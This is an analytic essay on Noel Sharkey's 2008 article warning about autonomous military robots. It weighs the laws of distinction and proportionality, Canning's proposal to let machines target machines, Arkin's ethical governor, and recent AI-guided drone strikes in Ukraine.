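# Noel Sharkey's "Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom: AI Robots and War" (2008)

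## The 2008 article and the military plans behind it

*Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom: AI Robots and War* (2008) is a four-page article by Noel Sharkey about robots as weapons. It appeared in the July/August 2008 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine for artificial intelligence researchers (volume 23, number 4, pages 14–17). Sharkey was then professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield in England, where he also held a chair in public engagement, and British television viewers knew him from the BBC series *Robot Wars*. His thesis was that the US military, which in 2008 still had a person decide on every use of lethal force by a robot, might soon let machines take that decision themselves. He doubted that artificial intelligence could tell innocent people from combatants, as the laws of war demand. (The laws of war, or international humanitarian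 law, are the treaties and customs that limit conduct in armed conflict.)

In Greek myth, Apollo gave the Trojan princess Cassandra the power of prophecy. When she refused him, he cursed her so that nobody would believe her, and the Trojans ignored her warnings until their city fell. A false prophet of doom is someone whose warnings are wrong. The title therefore leaves open both whether the forecast would come true and whether anyone would listen. These questions are hard to separate, because a warning that people act on in time can look false years later.

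Here, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Sharkey defined the term in almost the same words in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). With a human in the loop, by contrast, a person must approve each use of lethal force. Engineers also call a vehicle autonomous when it steers itself, even if a person fires its gun, and much of the argument over the American plans depends on which meaning applies.

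### Robots in Iraq and the plans for more

In the article Sharkey put the number of US ground robots in Iraq at more than 4,000, most of them for bomb disposal. Counts from those years differ. Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War* gives 150 at the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. Sharkey's figure is probably lower than the last of these partly because it is older; it seems to come from a September 2007 press report. Very few of the robots carried guns. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), an essay for a German computing journal, Sharkey counted three that did, all Talon SWORDS made by Foster-Miller.

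Aircraft carried the heavier weapons. By the end of 2006, Predators armed with Hellfire missiles had flown about 400,000 mission hours. They could navigate and search for targets, but an operator thousands of miles away in Nevada made the final decision to fire. Sharkey raised no special objection to this arrangement. In the winter 2008 newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British association, he described a 2002 strike in which a Predator steered itself above a car of al-Qaida suspects while pilots 7,000 miles away decided to kill them. He wrote that such a strike carries the same ethical responsibilities as any traditional air strike.

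The military's published plans alarmed Sharkey, and he named several of them in the newsletter. The largest was Future Combat Systems, the US Army's programme for a new generation of networked vehicles, some with crews and some without. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) described it as an attempt to build a "robot army" by 2012. Sharkey gave its cost as $230 billion, which is right for the whole programme but gives an exaggerated impression of how much was for robots. In a letter of March 2008, he wrote that spending on unmanned systems would exceed $24 billion, about a tenth of the total.

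In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, Congress had also set a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. But the act refers to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", and a remotely controlled vehicle has a person who decides when to fire. In 2005 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, urged the Navy and Marine Corps to "aggressively exploit the considerable warfighting benefits offered by autonomous vehicles", by gaining experience with the vehicles they already had and using the lessons to develop better ones. That recommendation is about vehicles and does not mention choosing targets.

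In the wording Sharkey relied on, none of these three documents is a plan for machines that decide whom to kill. He inferred the need for such machines from what it would take to make the plans work, and his reasoning is clearest in the 2009 essay and the March 2008 letter. Remotely operated machines are expensive to build and need many support staff. The Army wanted robots as a "force multiplier", so that a single soldier could start a large attack from the ground and the air. But one soldier cannot steer several robots at once, and steering even one takes that soldier away from other duties. A person is also slower than a computer, needing at least hundreds of milliseconds to make a decision that a computer can make in nanoseconds. Sharkey also worried about heavily armed robots sent on deep missions, out of radio contact.

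The staffing argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Sharkey drew. A soldier could send out ten robots that find their own way and still approve each shot, much as the Predator's crew did in 2002. But the soldier could not weigh ten shots at the same moment, or approve anything over a dead radio link. These limits create the pressure to remove the person, which grows with the number of machines and the pace of the fight.

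Sharkey did have more direct evidence that people in the services were thinking about robots that fire by themselves. The Navy engineer John Canning had proposed letting machines target other machines while humans targeted humans. The Army was funding the roboticist Ronald Arkin to design an artificial conscience, software meant to stop a robot from using force that the laws of war forbid. There would be little need for either project if a person always decided whether to fire.

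Sharkey's evidence from demonstrations was more mixed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had staged races for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert and, in 2007, through a mock city. In February 2008 it presented the Crusher, a 6.5-ton robot truck without seats or a steering wheel, which Sharkey admitted was only a demonstration project. He also wrote in the March letter that the arms company BAE Systems had tested software for a squadron of planes that "could select their own targets". BAE made a weaker claim in the statement Sharkey quoted a year later, describing several unmanned aircraft "autonomously completing a series of tasks".

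### The rules of war at issue

Sharkey measured these plans mainly against two legal rules. One is discrimination, which lawyers usually call distinction. It is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. Article 48 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the parties to a conflict to "distinguish between the civilian population and combatants" at all times. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the listed categories of fighters. If there is doubt about a person's status, that person counts as a civilian.

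The rule of proportionality in Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It does not forbid all civilian deaths. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but the American counterinsurgency manual that Sharkey quoted in 2009 has the rule in nearly the same words. Both texts leave the judgement to the commander, without giving a numerical limit or a method for calculating one.

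### The appeal to AI researchers

The readers of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* were the people whose work might end up in such weapons, and Sharkey devoted part of the article to the responsibilities of AI researchers who take on military projects. Judging by his other writing from the period, he mainly thought they had a duty to be candid. He did not ask colleagues to refuse all military work. In the March letter he said that he was neither politically active nor anti-military, and that he limited himself to weapons built on research from his own field because he knew what that research could not yet do.

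Sharkey thought the people buying the machines did not understand AI. Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reports him complaining that the military had "a strange view of AI", and in the newsletter he placed policymakers' understanding of the subject "in the realms of science fiction and myth". If he was right, a researcher's optimistic remark about what robots will soon be able to do can cause harm. Sharkey feared that military public relations would use projects like the artificial conscience to quiet opposition, arguing that the weapons might as well go ahead because robots able to tell combatants from civilians were coming anyway. By the time of *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he was blaming roboticists directly. He thought some of them believed the myth and others wanted publicity.

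Other roboticists took a stricter position. *No Evil Robots*, a web page at Simon Fraser University in Canada, tells robotics researchers that they can choose today whether to build autonomous killer robots, and that if they do not, the machines "can never menace us". This approach depends on nearly everyone abstaining, whereas a researcher who speaks frankly about what a vision system can and cannot recognise is of some use even when acting alone.

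### The warning and its first critic

The article was Sharkey's third or fourth public attempt to warn about armed robots. The first was a *Guardian* piece in August 2007, which The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007) excerpted a few days later. The *Guardian* piece already contained most of his later themes. Armed robots had just arrived in Iraq, and he saw them as the latest step towards a world where robots decide "who, where and when to kill". He wrote that the machines that would make these decisions were "not bright enough to be called stupid". He also thought falling prices could start an arms race, and he called for international legislation and a code of ethics.

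In February 2008 Sharkey made his case to a professional audience in a keynote address to the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. Times Higher Education reported that he focused this time on terrorism. Robot prices were falling and hobbyists could buy the components, so "it wouldn't require a lot of skill to make autonomous robot weapons". He wanted the international community to assess the risks immediately. His university issued a press release headlined "Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity", which reached John Keller, an American journalist who blogged for the trade magazine *Military & Aerospace Electronics*.

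Keller (2008) was unimpressed by Sharkey's argument, which he read as a call to ban robots because they can do bad things. He compared this to gun control, arguing that if robots were banned, only criminals and terrorists would have them. He thought an arms race might well be starting, but that nobody could prevent it, since no weapon had ever been invented and then left unused. He did not want the United Nations involved. Sharkey's central claim was that the United States was giving priority to robots that decide whom to kill. Keller saw "little chance of this", because the doctrine of a man in the loop was "part of the fabric of military procedures" and fear of lawsuits would keep any manufacturer from handing life-and-death decisions to a machine. For the same reason, he dismissed the worry that robots cannot recognise civilians.

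To his credit, Keller printed Sharkey's reply at length a month later, in *Another view* (2008). Sharkey first narrowed his claim. He had no problem with robots that keep a man in the loop, and after nearly thirty years in robotics he was not calling for a ban on all robots. He did not blame Keller for his disbelief about the doctrine, because he had shared it until he read the service roadmaps and talked to officers about them. He recommended the Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007–2032*, published the previous December.

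Sharkey rejected the comparison with guns because he thought responsibility was harder to assign for a robot. When someone shoots an innocent person, the shooter is guilty, because the gun does not decide whom to kill. With an autonomous robot, the blame is spread along a chain from the manufacturer, designer and programmer to the generals and the operator, and it may be that nobody is held responsible. He also did not see why criminals sending out robots to shoot innocent people would give good citizens a reason to do the same. He granted that the UN was slow, but he proposed severely restricting or banning these weapons until they could pass an "innocents discrimination test" in real-life conditions.

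That is a conditional ban, and firmer than what he had asked for in 2007. It does not really answer Keller's best point, that a country that gives up a useful weapon may face an enemy who has not. Sharkey's answer about robots shooting innocents covers terrorists well enough, but it barely addresses a rival army whose robots shoot soldiers. Keller described American practice in 2008 correctly, and Sharkey described it the same way in the article. They disagreed about how long that practice would last without international guidelines on such robots, which Sharkey pointed out did not exist.

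### What became of the plans

In April 2009 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, announced that he would cancel the crewed vehicles in Future Combat Systems, which he thought poorly suited to what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon closed the whole programme that summer. When Congress's 2015 deadline passed, the Army's tanks and fighting vehicles still had crews. The plans of 2008 were thus a poor guide to timing. But the laws of war were not the reason the Pentagon dropped them, and it remained interested in autonomy.

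In November 2012, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, a written policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as Sharkey does. He told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the United States had "started this off" with its one-line definition (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not ban such weapons, nor does it require a person to approve each shot, a rule Keller had thought was part of military procedure.

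The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept that approach, but the directive's vocabulary is still disputed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) called for an update in July 2026, arguing that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of robotic and autonomous systems across the US forces. He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and promised new career paths for "autonomous warfighters" (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). The Army is setting up its own command, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, under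 an order of 1 October (Scanlon 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

The joint command does not exist yet. Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), in which the officials preparing the command aim for initial operations by 1 October 2027 and want to nominate a commander by 7 January. Their stated mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", meaning that cheap machines should destroy expensive ones. This is close to the force multiplier of 2008, but with far more machines expected for each soldier. A new combatant command needs legislation, and the officials plan to confer with Congress by the end of December. They wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate his existing powers.

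## "Let machines target machines": can a robot tell a civilian from a fighter?

John Canning, an engineer at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, had helped to alarm Sharkey with his work. In his briefing *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, Canning complained that the military kept an operator "welded" to each armed robot so that it would not kill someone by accident. He thought this was a "performance- and cost-killer" with large numbers of robots. He proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men", which he thought would allow armed robots to avoid the problem of discrimination.

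The robot would use several kinds of sensor to find weapons, including imaging radar and infrared cameras, because Canning did not expect any single sensor to be enough. When it found a weapon, it would warn the person using it, perhaps through a long-range loudspeaker, and give them a chance to abandon it. If they stayed, the robot could drive them off with a non-lethal device such as Active Denial, a beam that heats the skin painfully, and then destroy the weapon. Anyone who kept using the weapon might die. Commanders would sometimes need to attack people directly, for instance to disable an enemy's command structure, and an operator would then take over by remote control. Canning called the switch between these modes a "Dial-a-Level" of autonomy.

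The laws of war do not require this restriction. They allow attacks on enemy combatants as well as their equipment, and Canning quoted an Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who saw no legal difference between targeting a gun and targeting the person holding it. The idea appealed because every new American weapon has to pass a legal review of whether its users can direct it at lawful targets. In a chapter he wrote with Gerhard Dabringer for *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Canning said Navy lawyers had told him they would insist on a person in the loop for any robot designed to target people. They might let a robot fire by itself if it attacked only the "bow" or the "arrow", and never the "archer".

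Canning could also point to weapons that the military has already used. The Aegis system on Navy ships has a mode that deals with air threats from detection to kill without anyone touching the controls. Patriot batteries can shoot down missiles automatically. The CAPTOR mine, which the Navy used until 2000, listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and launched a torpedo. People may die in such attacks, but Canning regarded their deaths as a secondary consequence of destroying a weapon. He saw the same distinction between targeting people and targeting weapons in landmines, since most countries have abandoned anti-personnel mines while anti-tank mines cause much less debate. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Canning himself attributed the outcry over anti-personnel mines to the decades for which they stay lethal, which has little to do with whether they target people or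 weapons.

### Weapons in people's hands

The ship and missile systems attack large objects in the air or at sea, where there are usually few civilians. A rifle in a town is different because a bullet that destroys it will probably hit whoever is holding it. In the 2008 newsletter, Sharkey objected that a robot "could not pinpoint a weapon without pinpointing the person using it".

By 2010 Canning had a partial answer to Sharkey's objection. Canning and Dabringer distinguish weapons that an enemy carries from weapons that he rides in. Against the second kind, a robot might wreck a ship's steering or poke a hole in a tank's gun barrel and leave the crew alive, although it could lawfully kill them. For carried weapons, Canning described his "dream machine", which walks up to a soldier, takes his rifle, saws it in half with a diamond-tipped saw, hands back the pieces and wishes him a nice day.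 Sharkey's objection would not apply to such a robot. But the robots that the Army was arming in Iraq carried ordinary guns, and a robot with an ordinary gun has to shoot the person carrying a weapon to disable it.

Sharkey also doubted that a robot could tell weapons from other things. He imagined a robot in a city at war killing a child who points her ice cream at it because she wants to share. The example's force depends on how good the recognition software is, and Canning's warning would at least give the child a moment to run. Sharkey added that an enemy could trick a robot into killing civilians. Canning had worried about that too, and wanted robots to record their sensor data, much as police cars film traffic stops. The recordings might show who was to blame, but only after civilians had been killed.

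Even a robot that recognised every weapon correctly would attack some of the wrong people. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that in many war zones men carry guns as a matter of honour, and that an old tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. Canning did not claim to have solved this. He and Dabringer wrote that insurgents and civilians dress alike, and that telling them apart is a tough problem for human troops that "won't be any easier for a machine". Canning's proposal avoids the problem, but only where a robot can attack a weapon without first working out who is using it.

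### Definitions, sensors and intentions

In the 2009 essay, Sharkey argued that no existing robot could tell a civilian from a fighter, for three reasons. Nobody can give a computer a usable definition of a civilian. Even with a definition, the robot's sensors would not supply the facts needed to apply it. And when fighters wear no uniform, recognising them requires understanding what people intend.

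Sharkey argues that a programmer can easily write the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot", but that it is useless unless the computer has some way to establish who is a civilian. He could not find a definition in the law that would provide one. The Geneva Convention of 1949 relies on common sense, he wrote, and Article 50 of Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only by what a civilian is not.

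A computer could apply a negative definition such as "anyone not on this list" if it could apply the list itself. The difficulty is in the list, which includes members of the armed forces, militias under a responsible commander, and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. Whether a man belongs to a militia depends on his relations with other people, and he may look just like a neighbour who does not belong. Article 51 adds that civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, so a farmer's legal protection can change within a day even if he wears the same clothes.

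A programmer could build on the Protocol's rule about doubtful cases and make the robot hold its fire whenever it was unsure. Sparrow thinks such arrangements run into the same problem, because if we cannot trust a machine's judgement, we cannot trust it to detect when that judgement is unreliable. A robot that did hold its fire in every doubtful case would be safe enough but of little use against insurgents, and Sharkey thought fighting insurgents was its whole purpose.

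Machine learning software doesn't need a written definition, because it finds patterns in a large number of labelled examples. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, replied to Sharkey that the range of learning methods made his claim untrue. This is a good reply to the demand for a written definition, which reflects an older style of programming, but somebody still has to label the examples. Anyone can label a photograph "man with rifle", but to label it "militia member" a person has to know things about the man that the photograph does not show.

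The step about sensors is the part of Sharkey's argument that depends most on the technology of 2008. Sharkey thought that robots' cameras, infrared, sonar, lasers and other sensors might show that something was human but not much else. Some laboratory systems could recognise faces, but not those of real people who were moving, and British teenagers were using hooded jackets to defeat surveillance cameras. Even Musandu admitted five years later that 15.8% accuracy in recognising objects, across 20,000 categories, was not good enough for war, and that the computers that produced such results were too large for a drone. Much has changed since then. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes drones that carry a computer costing a few hundred dollars, and software that can learn categories such as "military truck" or "person" from thousands of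 images.

Better cameras would not help a robot judge people's intentions. Sharkey accepted that if all combatants wore clearly marked uniforms, or better still radio tags, robots might raise few problems beyond those of ordinary bombing. But against insurgents, a soldier has to work out what people are doing and what they are likely to do next. Sharkey's examples were children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. The burial is more about restraint than about telling civilians from fighters, since fighters at a graveside may still be lawful targets. The children are a better example, because a robot could identify every object in the scene correctly and still have no reason not to shoot.

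How far this step depends on the state of AI in 2008 is less clear. In 2012 Sharkey wrote that human-level discrimination "may be computationally intractable", meaning that no practical amount of computing would achieve it. He suspected this but offered no proof, and said that as a scientist he could not rule out a surprise. Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer making such judgements without human-level general intelligence. On either view, advances in machine reasoning, but not in cameras, could weaken the objection.

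People are not very good at this either. CNA (2018), a research organisation that advises the US military, found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Sharkey claimed in 2012 that machines could not be relied on to discriminate "as well as human soldiers can", which is a lower standard than his examples suggest. But soldiers on the ground can sometimes make up for what they cannot see by waiting, asking questions, or calling someone who knows the village.

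### The BLU-108 and the robot that roams

The law does not require a weapon to recognise civilians by itself, and an artillery shell, for example, cannot. In 2009 Sharkey explored this using the BLU-108, a submunition from Textron Defense Systems that he thought was arguably already a robot. It parachutes towards the ground until an altitude sensor fires a rocket that spins it upwards, and then it releases four warheads, called Skeets, at right angles to one another. Each Skeet has an infrared sensor that detects hot objects and a laser that measures their profile. These can pick out a vehicle but cannot tell a tank from a bus, so over a civilian area the Skeets would destroy buses, cars and lorries.

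Sharkey thought the weapon stayed within the law only because a person decides where to drop it. Its footprint extends 820 feet in every direction, a circle of about 20 hectares (50 acres). Someone can look at an area of that size, see a column of tanks and no buses, and be fairly confident that this will still be true moments later. The sensors then only have to find hot objects, because the person has already distinguished military targets from civilian ones.

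A roaming robot removes this safeguard. A drone that flies 50 kilometres and searches a strip half a kilometre wide covers 25 square kilometres, more than a hundred times the area of the BLU-108's circle. It may reach the far end long after anyone last checked for buses. As Sharkey noted, only fuel or battery power limits such a robot, and it can travel beyond the operator's line of sight. He also worried about an Air Force request for submunitions able to "reacquire the target of interest". If the targeted truck overtook a school bus, the weapon might lock on to the bus instead.

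A weapon that targets only machines, as Canning wanted, can still endanger civilians. The Israeli Harpy circles until it detects a radar signal, compares the signal with a database, and dives on the radar if the signal does not appear to be friendly. Sharkey pointed out that the Harpy cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

Limits on where and when a robot operates can therefore partly make up for what its sensors cannot distinguish. Sharkey accepted this in 2009, writing that the law could treat robots confined to a "kill box" in the same way as a bombing mission. Sparrow goes further, arguing that critics are wrong to call autonomous weapons "inherently indiscriminate". Submarine warfare involves few civilians, and military systems are fairly easy to distinguish from others in air combat or attacks on air defences. Tanks, and to a lesser extent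 warships, have shapes and radar or heat signatures that set them apart from cars and merchant vessels. He thinks existing systems can already make these distinctions reliably.

This is a substantial concession from someone who wants a ban, though Sparrow keeps some reservations even about these settings. A warship that has lost its guns and whose whole crew is working to keep it afloat is no longer a lawful target, but it may look the same on radar as one ready to fight.

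Because of that concession, Sparrow's own case for a ban does not depend on the machines making mistakes. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, we must treat the people we attack as persons and not just as parts of a situation. When an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody decides that this particular person should die, and Sparrow thinks this fails to respect the enemy's humanity, however accurate the machine is. He admits that the argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool of whoever sent it, the disrespect depends partly on conventions about what such a killing expresses. The line is hard to draw here, since soldiers have long fired shells at people they could not see, but Sparrow thinks the argument is still strong enough to justify a ban.

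### The fifty-year forecast and the drones in Ukraine

Sharkey gave different timescales for when robots might be able to tell civilians from fighters. In 2009 he expected that for the next 25 years robots in war would at best be like the BLU-108, able to sense a target but not to tell innocent people from combatants. In 2012 he thought machines might move towards limited visual discrimination within fifty years, in narrowly constrained circumstances. Nathan, in *The art of war*, an editorial for the British magazine *The Engineer*, reports his view more simply, saying that AI was 50 years away from reliably distinguishing friend from foe.

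Fifty years was far too long an estimate for object recognition. Sparrow thought in 2016 that machines could already recognise tanks and aircraft. The 2009 forecast, which runs until 2034, was about recognising people's status, such as whether they are civilians or fighters. The drones in Ukraine have so far been consistent with it.

Recognition software can still give weight to the wrong thing. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, presents a scenario in which software helps a submarine crew identify vessels through the periscope. The software cannot determine whether a fishing boat is civilian or military, and a heat map over the image shows that the boat's harpoon is biasing the result towards "military". The scenario is hypothetical,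 but it closely resembles Sharkey's ice cream example and comes from people who develop such systems. They want a human to remain the "final and sole decision-maker".

Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) summarises press reports from January that both sides in the war in Ukraine were using drones that sometimes completed the final seconds of an attack on their own. Kramer explains that in this "last mile" arrangement, a remote pilot selects the target and the software takes over for the final approach. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person chose its target.

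A Russian drone that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 went a step further. Kramer reports that its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, and that near the station its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Ukrainian officials read the drone's unencrypted computer and found that its makers had trained it to recognise such tanks. The drone crashed into a wall and exploded before reaching them, and the dead included Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

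Sparrow doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people chose the type of target and the station, and that weapons like the Harpy have long had this capacity. He is right that the software had little left to choose, but the drone does meet the definition of an autonomous weapon if nobody picked the individual tank. Better recognition would not have made the attack lawful, because a propane tank at a petrol station is normally a civilian object and the people who programmed the drone had already chosen to attack one.

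An earlier Ukrainian test involved much less discrimination. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* in June 2026 that his drones had attacked Russian soldiers in 2024 in a "Terminator mode", with no video link and no human direction. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* puts the number of drones at ten. Piloted drones that later inspected the area found a couple of dead soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The account rests on Kokhanovskyy's word, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed.

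If it is accurate, these drones worked much like the BLU-108, but over a distance. Any claim that the attack was lawful depends on someone's judgement that there were no civilians in the area. A soldier who tried to surrender after the drones were launched would still have had no protection, and without a video link nobody could have called them off.

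## The artificial conscience: can a robot weigh civilian deaths?

A robot that recognised every fighter correctly would still have to decide whether an attack was worth the civilian deaths it might cause. Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought software could apply the rule of proportionality and the other laws of war. The US Army Research Office funded a three-year project on this idea from 2006. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) said the aim was robots that might act more humanely than people do under great stress.

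Arkin's design was public before Sharkey's article came out. In a January 2008 blog post, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Schneier quoted the conclusions of Arkin's first long report, in which Arkin said it was "too early to tell whether this venture will be successful".

### How the ethical governor works

The design centres on the ethical governor, named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. If the software proposes an attack, the governor can allow, change or stop it.

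The governor makes its checks in a fixed order. The robot must have authority to use lethal force, and a person must have accepted responsibility for the mission. The robot must then have identified the target with certainty above a threshold that people set beforehand. If its certainty is too low, it does not fire, though it may try to get a better look.

The governor next checks the prohibitions, which programmers write as logical conditions. One prohibition is true when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. If any prohibition is true, the governor stops the attack and reports the reason. If none is true, it checks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and also stops the attack if there isn't one. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, which nobody can alter without a special two-key permission. The rules for a particular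 mission go into short-term memory.

The program estimates civilian harm only after this. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries different release points, adding up the likely building damage and casualties for each. It keeps the point that does the least harm without breaking a prohibition. If that harm is still too great, it tries a less effective weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, it does not attack. A table sets how much collateral damage is allowed at each of five levels of military necessity: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical.

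The team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one test the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor stops the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. Sharkey gives insurgents burying their dead as an example of a situation a robot would not understand. The governor gets this case right without understanding it, but would not protect mourners in an open field.

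In another test, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. Military necessity is at level 2. The program finds a bomb release point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the attack.

### Would robots behave better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argued that robots could eventually do better than soldiers, though not perfectly. He thought this was a low bar. A soldier who hesitates may die, so soldiers sometimes shoot before they are sure of the target. A robot does not become angry or frightened, and because it has no need to protect itself, it can wait until it is sure, even if the enemy destroys it.

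He also thought that robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore information that does not fit what they already believe. He said this probably played a part when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person. A robot serving alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter some of them.

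Arkin drew his evidence about soldiers from an anonymous mental health survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, which the US Army carried out in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, it was the fourth such survey of the war and the first to ask about battlefield ethics. About 10% of respondents said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all of them should be treated as insurgents. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

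Arkin reports that 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines surveyed would not commit themselves to reporting a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant, which implies that 55% of the soldiers would. But Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, put that share at 44% for the same survey. Both figures are bad, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

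The survey supports Arkin's view that anger and heavy fighting make soldiers behave worse, but it provides less evidence about whether a robot would make better decisions to fire. Many of the questions were about attitudes, and Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, told reporters that the troops were not acting on their thoughts about torture. The misconduct that soldiers admitted to was mostly insulting people, breaking property, and hitting or kicking civilians, whereas the governor controls only lethal force. The misidentifications that CNA studied in Afghanistan are a different problem from cruelty, although a robot that could risk waiting might avoid some of them too.

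Human feelings also protect civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) warned that removing people from the decision would weaken non-legal protections for civilians. Arkin's own evidence gives this some support. He cited a Second World War study in which only 15% of the soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. He discussed this under human failings, but the same reluctance to kill can save a civilian's life.

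Sharkey argued in 2012 that if soldiers behave badly, the military should find out where their ethical reasoning fails and train them better. Warner and colleagues had already tested something like this with an infantry brigade in Iraq. Officers led 60- to 90-minute discussions of clips from war films such as *Platoon*, and the officers and sergeants below them then did the same with their own troops. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 soldiers said they had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily. About three months afterwards, 5.0% of 421 soldiers said so. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the trained soldiers knew which answers their officers wanted. Even so, it is better evidence for training than Arkin had for robots, which he had tested only in simulation.

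### The weight that the law does not supply

In the 2009 essay, Sharkey's main objection to a robot that judges proportionality was that a computer needs a clear specification, and the law doesn't give one for when harm is "excessive" in relation to military advantage. He knew of no objective measure for comparing the death of an insurgent with the deaths of bystanders, especially children. Military advantage is also hard to measure. He thought planners should compare the likely military outcome of an attack with what would have happened without it, and leave out the political benefit of showing the public a dead enemy leader.

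The following example uses invented numbers and simplifies the legal test, which is whether the harm is excessive, not just whether it is larger than the gain. Suppose that destroying a target is worth V, that there is a 0.6 probability the target is there, and that planners expect four civilians to die. The expected gain is 0.6V. If each death counts as 0.1V, the harm is 0.4V, which is less than the gain. If each death counts as 0.2V, the harm is 0.8V, which is more. The harm equals the gain when each death counts as 0.15V. The arithmetic is easy, but the law does not specify V or how much each death should count.

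The probability is also uncertain. If it were 0.3, the expected gain would be 0.3V, which is less than the harm even at the lower weight. Sharkey gave two examples of how such estimates go wrong. In 2002, CIA Predator operators in Afghanistan mistook a man for Osama bin Laden, and their missile killed three people who, according to later reports, were local men looking for scrap metal. During the Vietnam War, South Vietnamese officials put people on an American assassination list to get rid of gambling debts or settle family quarrels. A robot given such a list would have no obvious way to detect that people had been added for these reasons.

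In 2012 Sharkey distinguished two proportionality problems. The easy one is choosing and aiming a weapon to reduce collateral damage, and the hard one is deciding whether to attack at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem, known as "bugsplat". Sharkey wrote that near a school with 200 children, such software might mean that an attack killed fifty of them instead of all.

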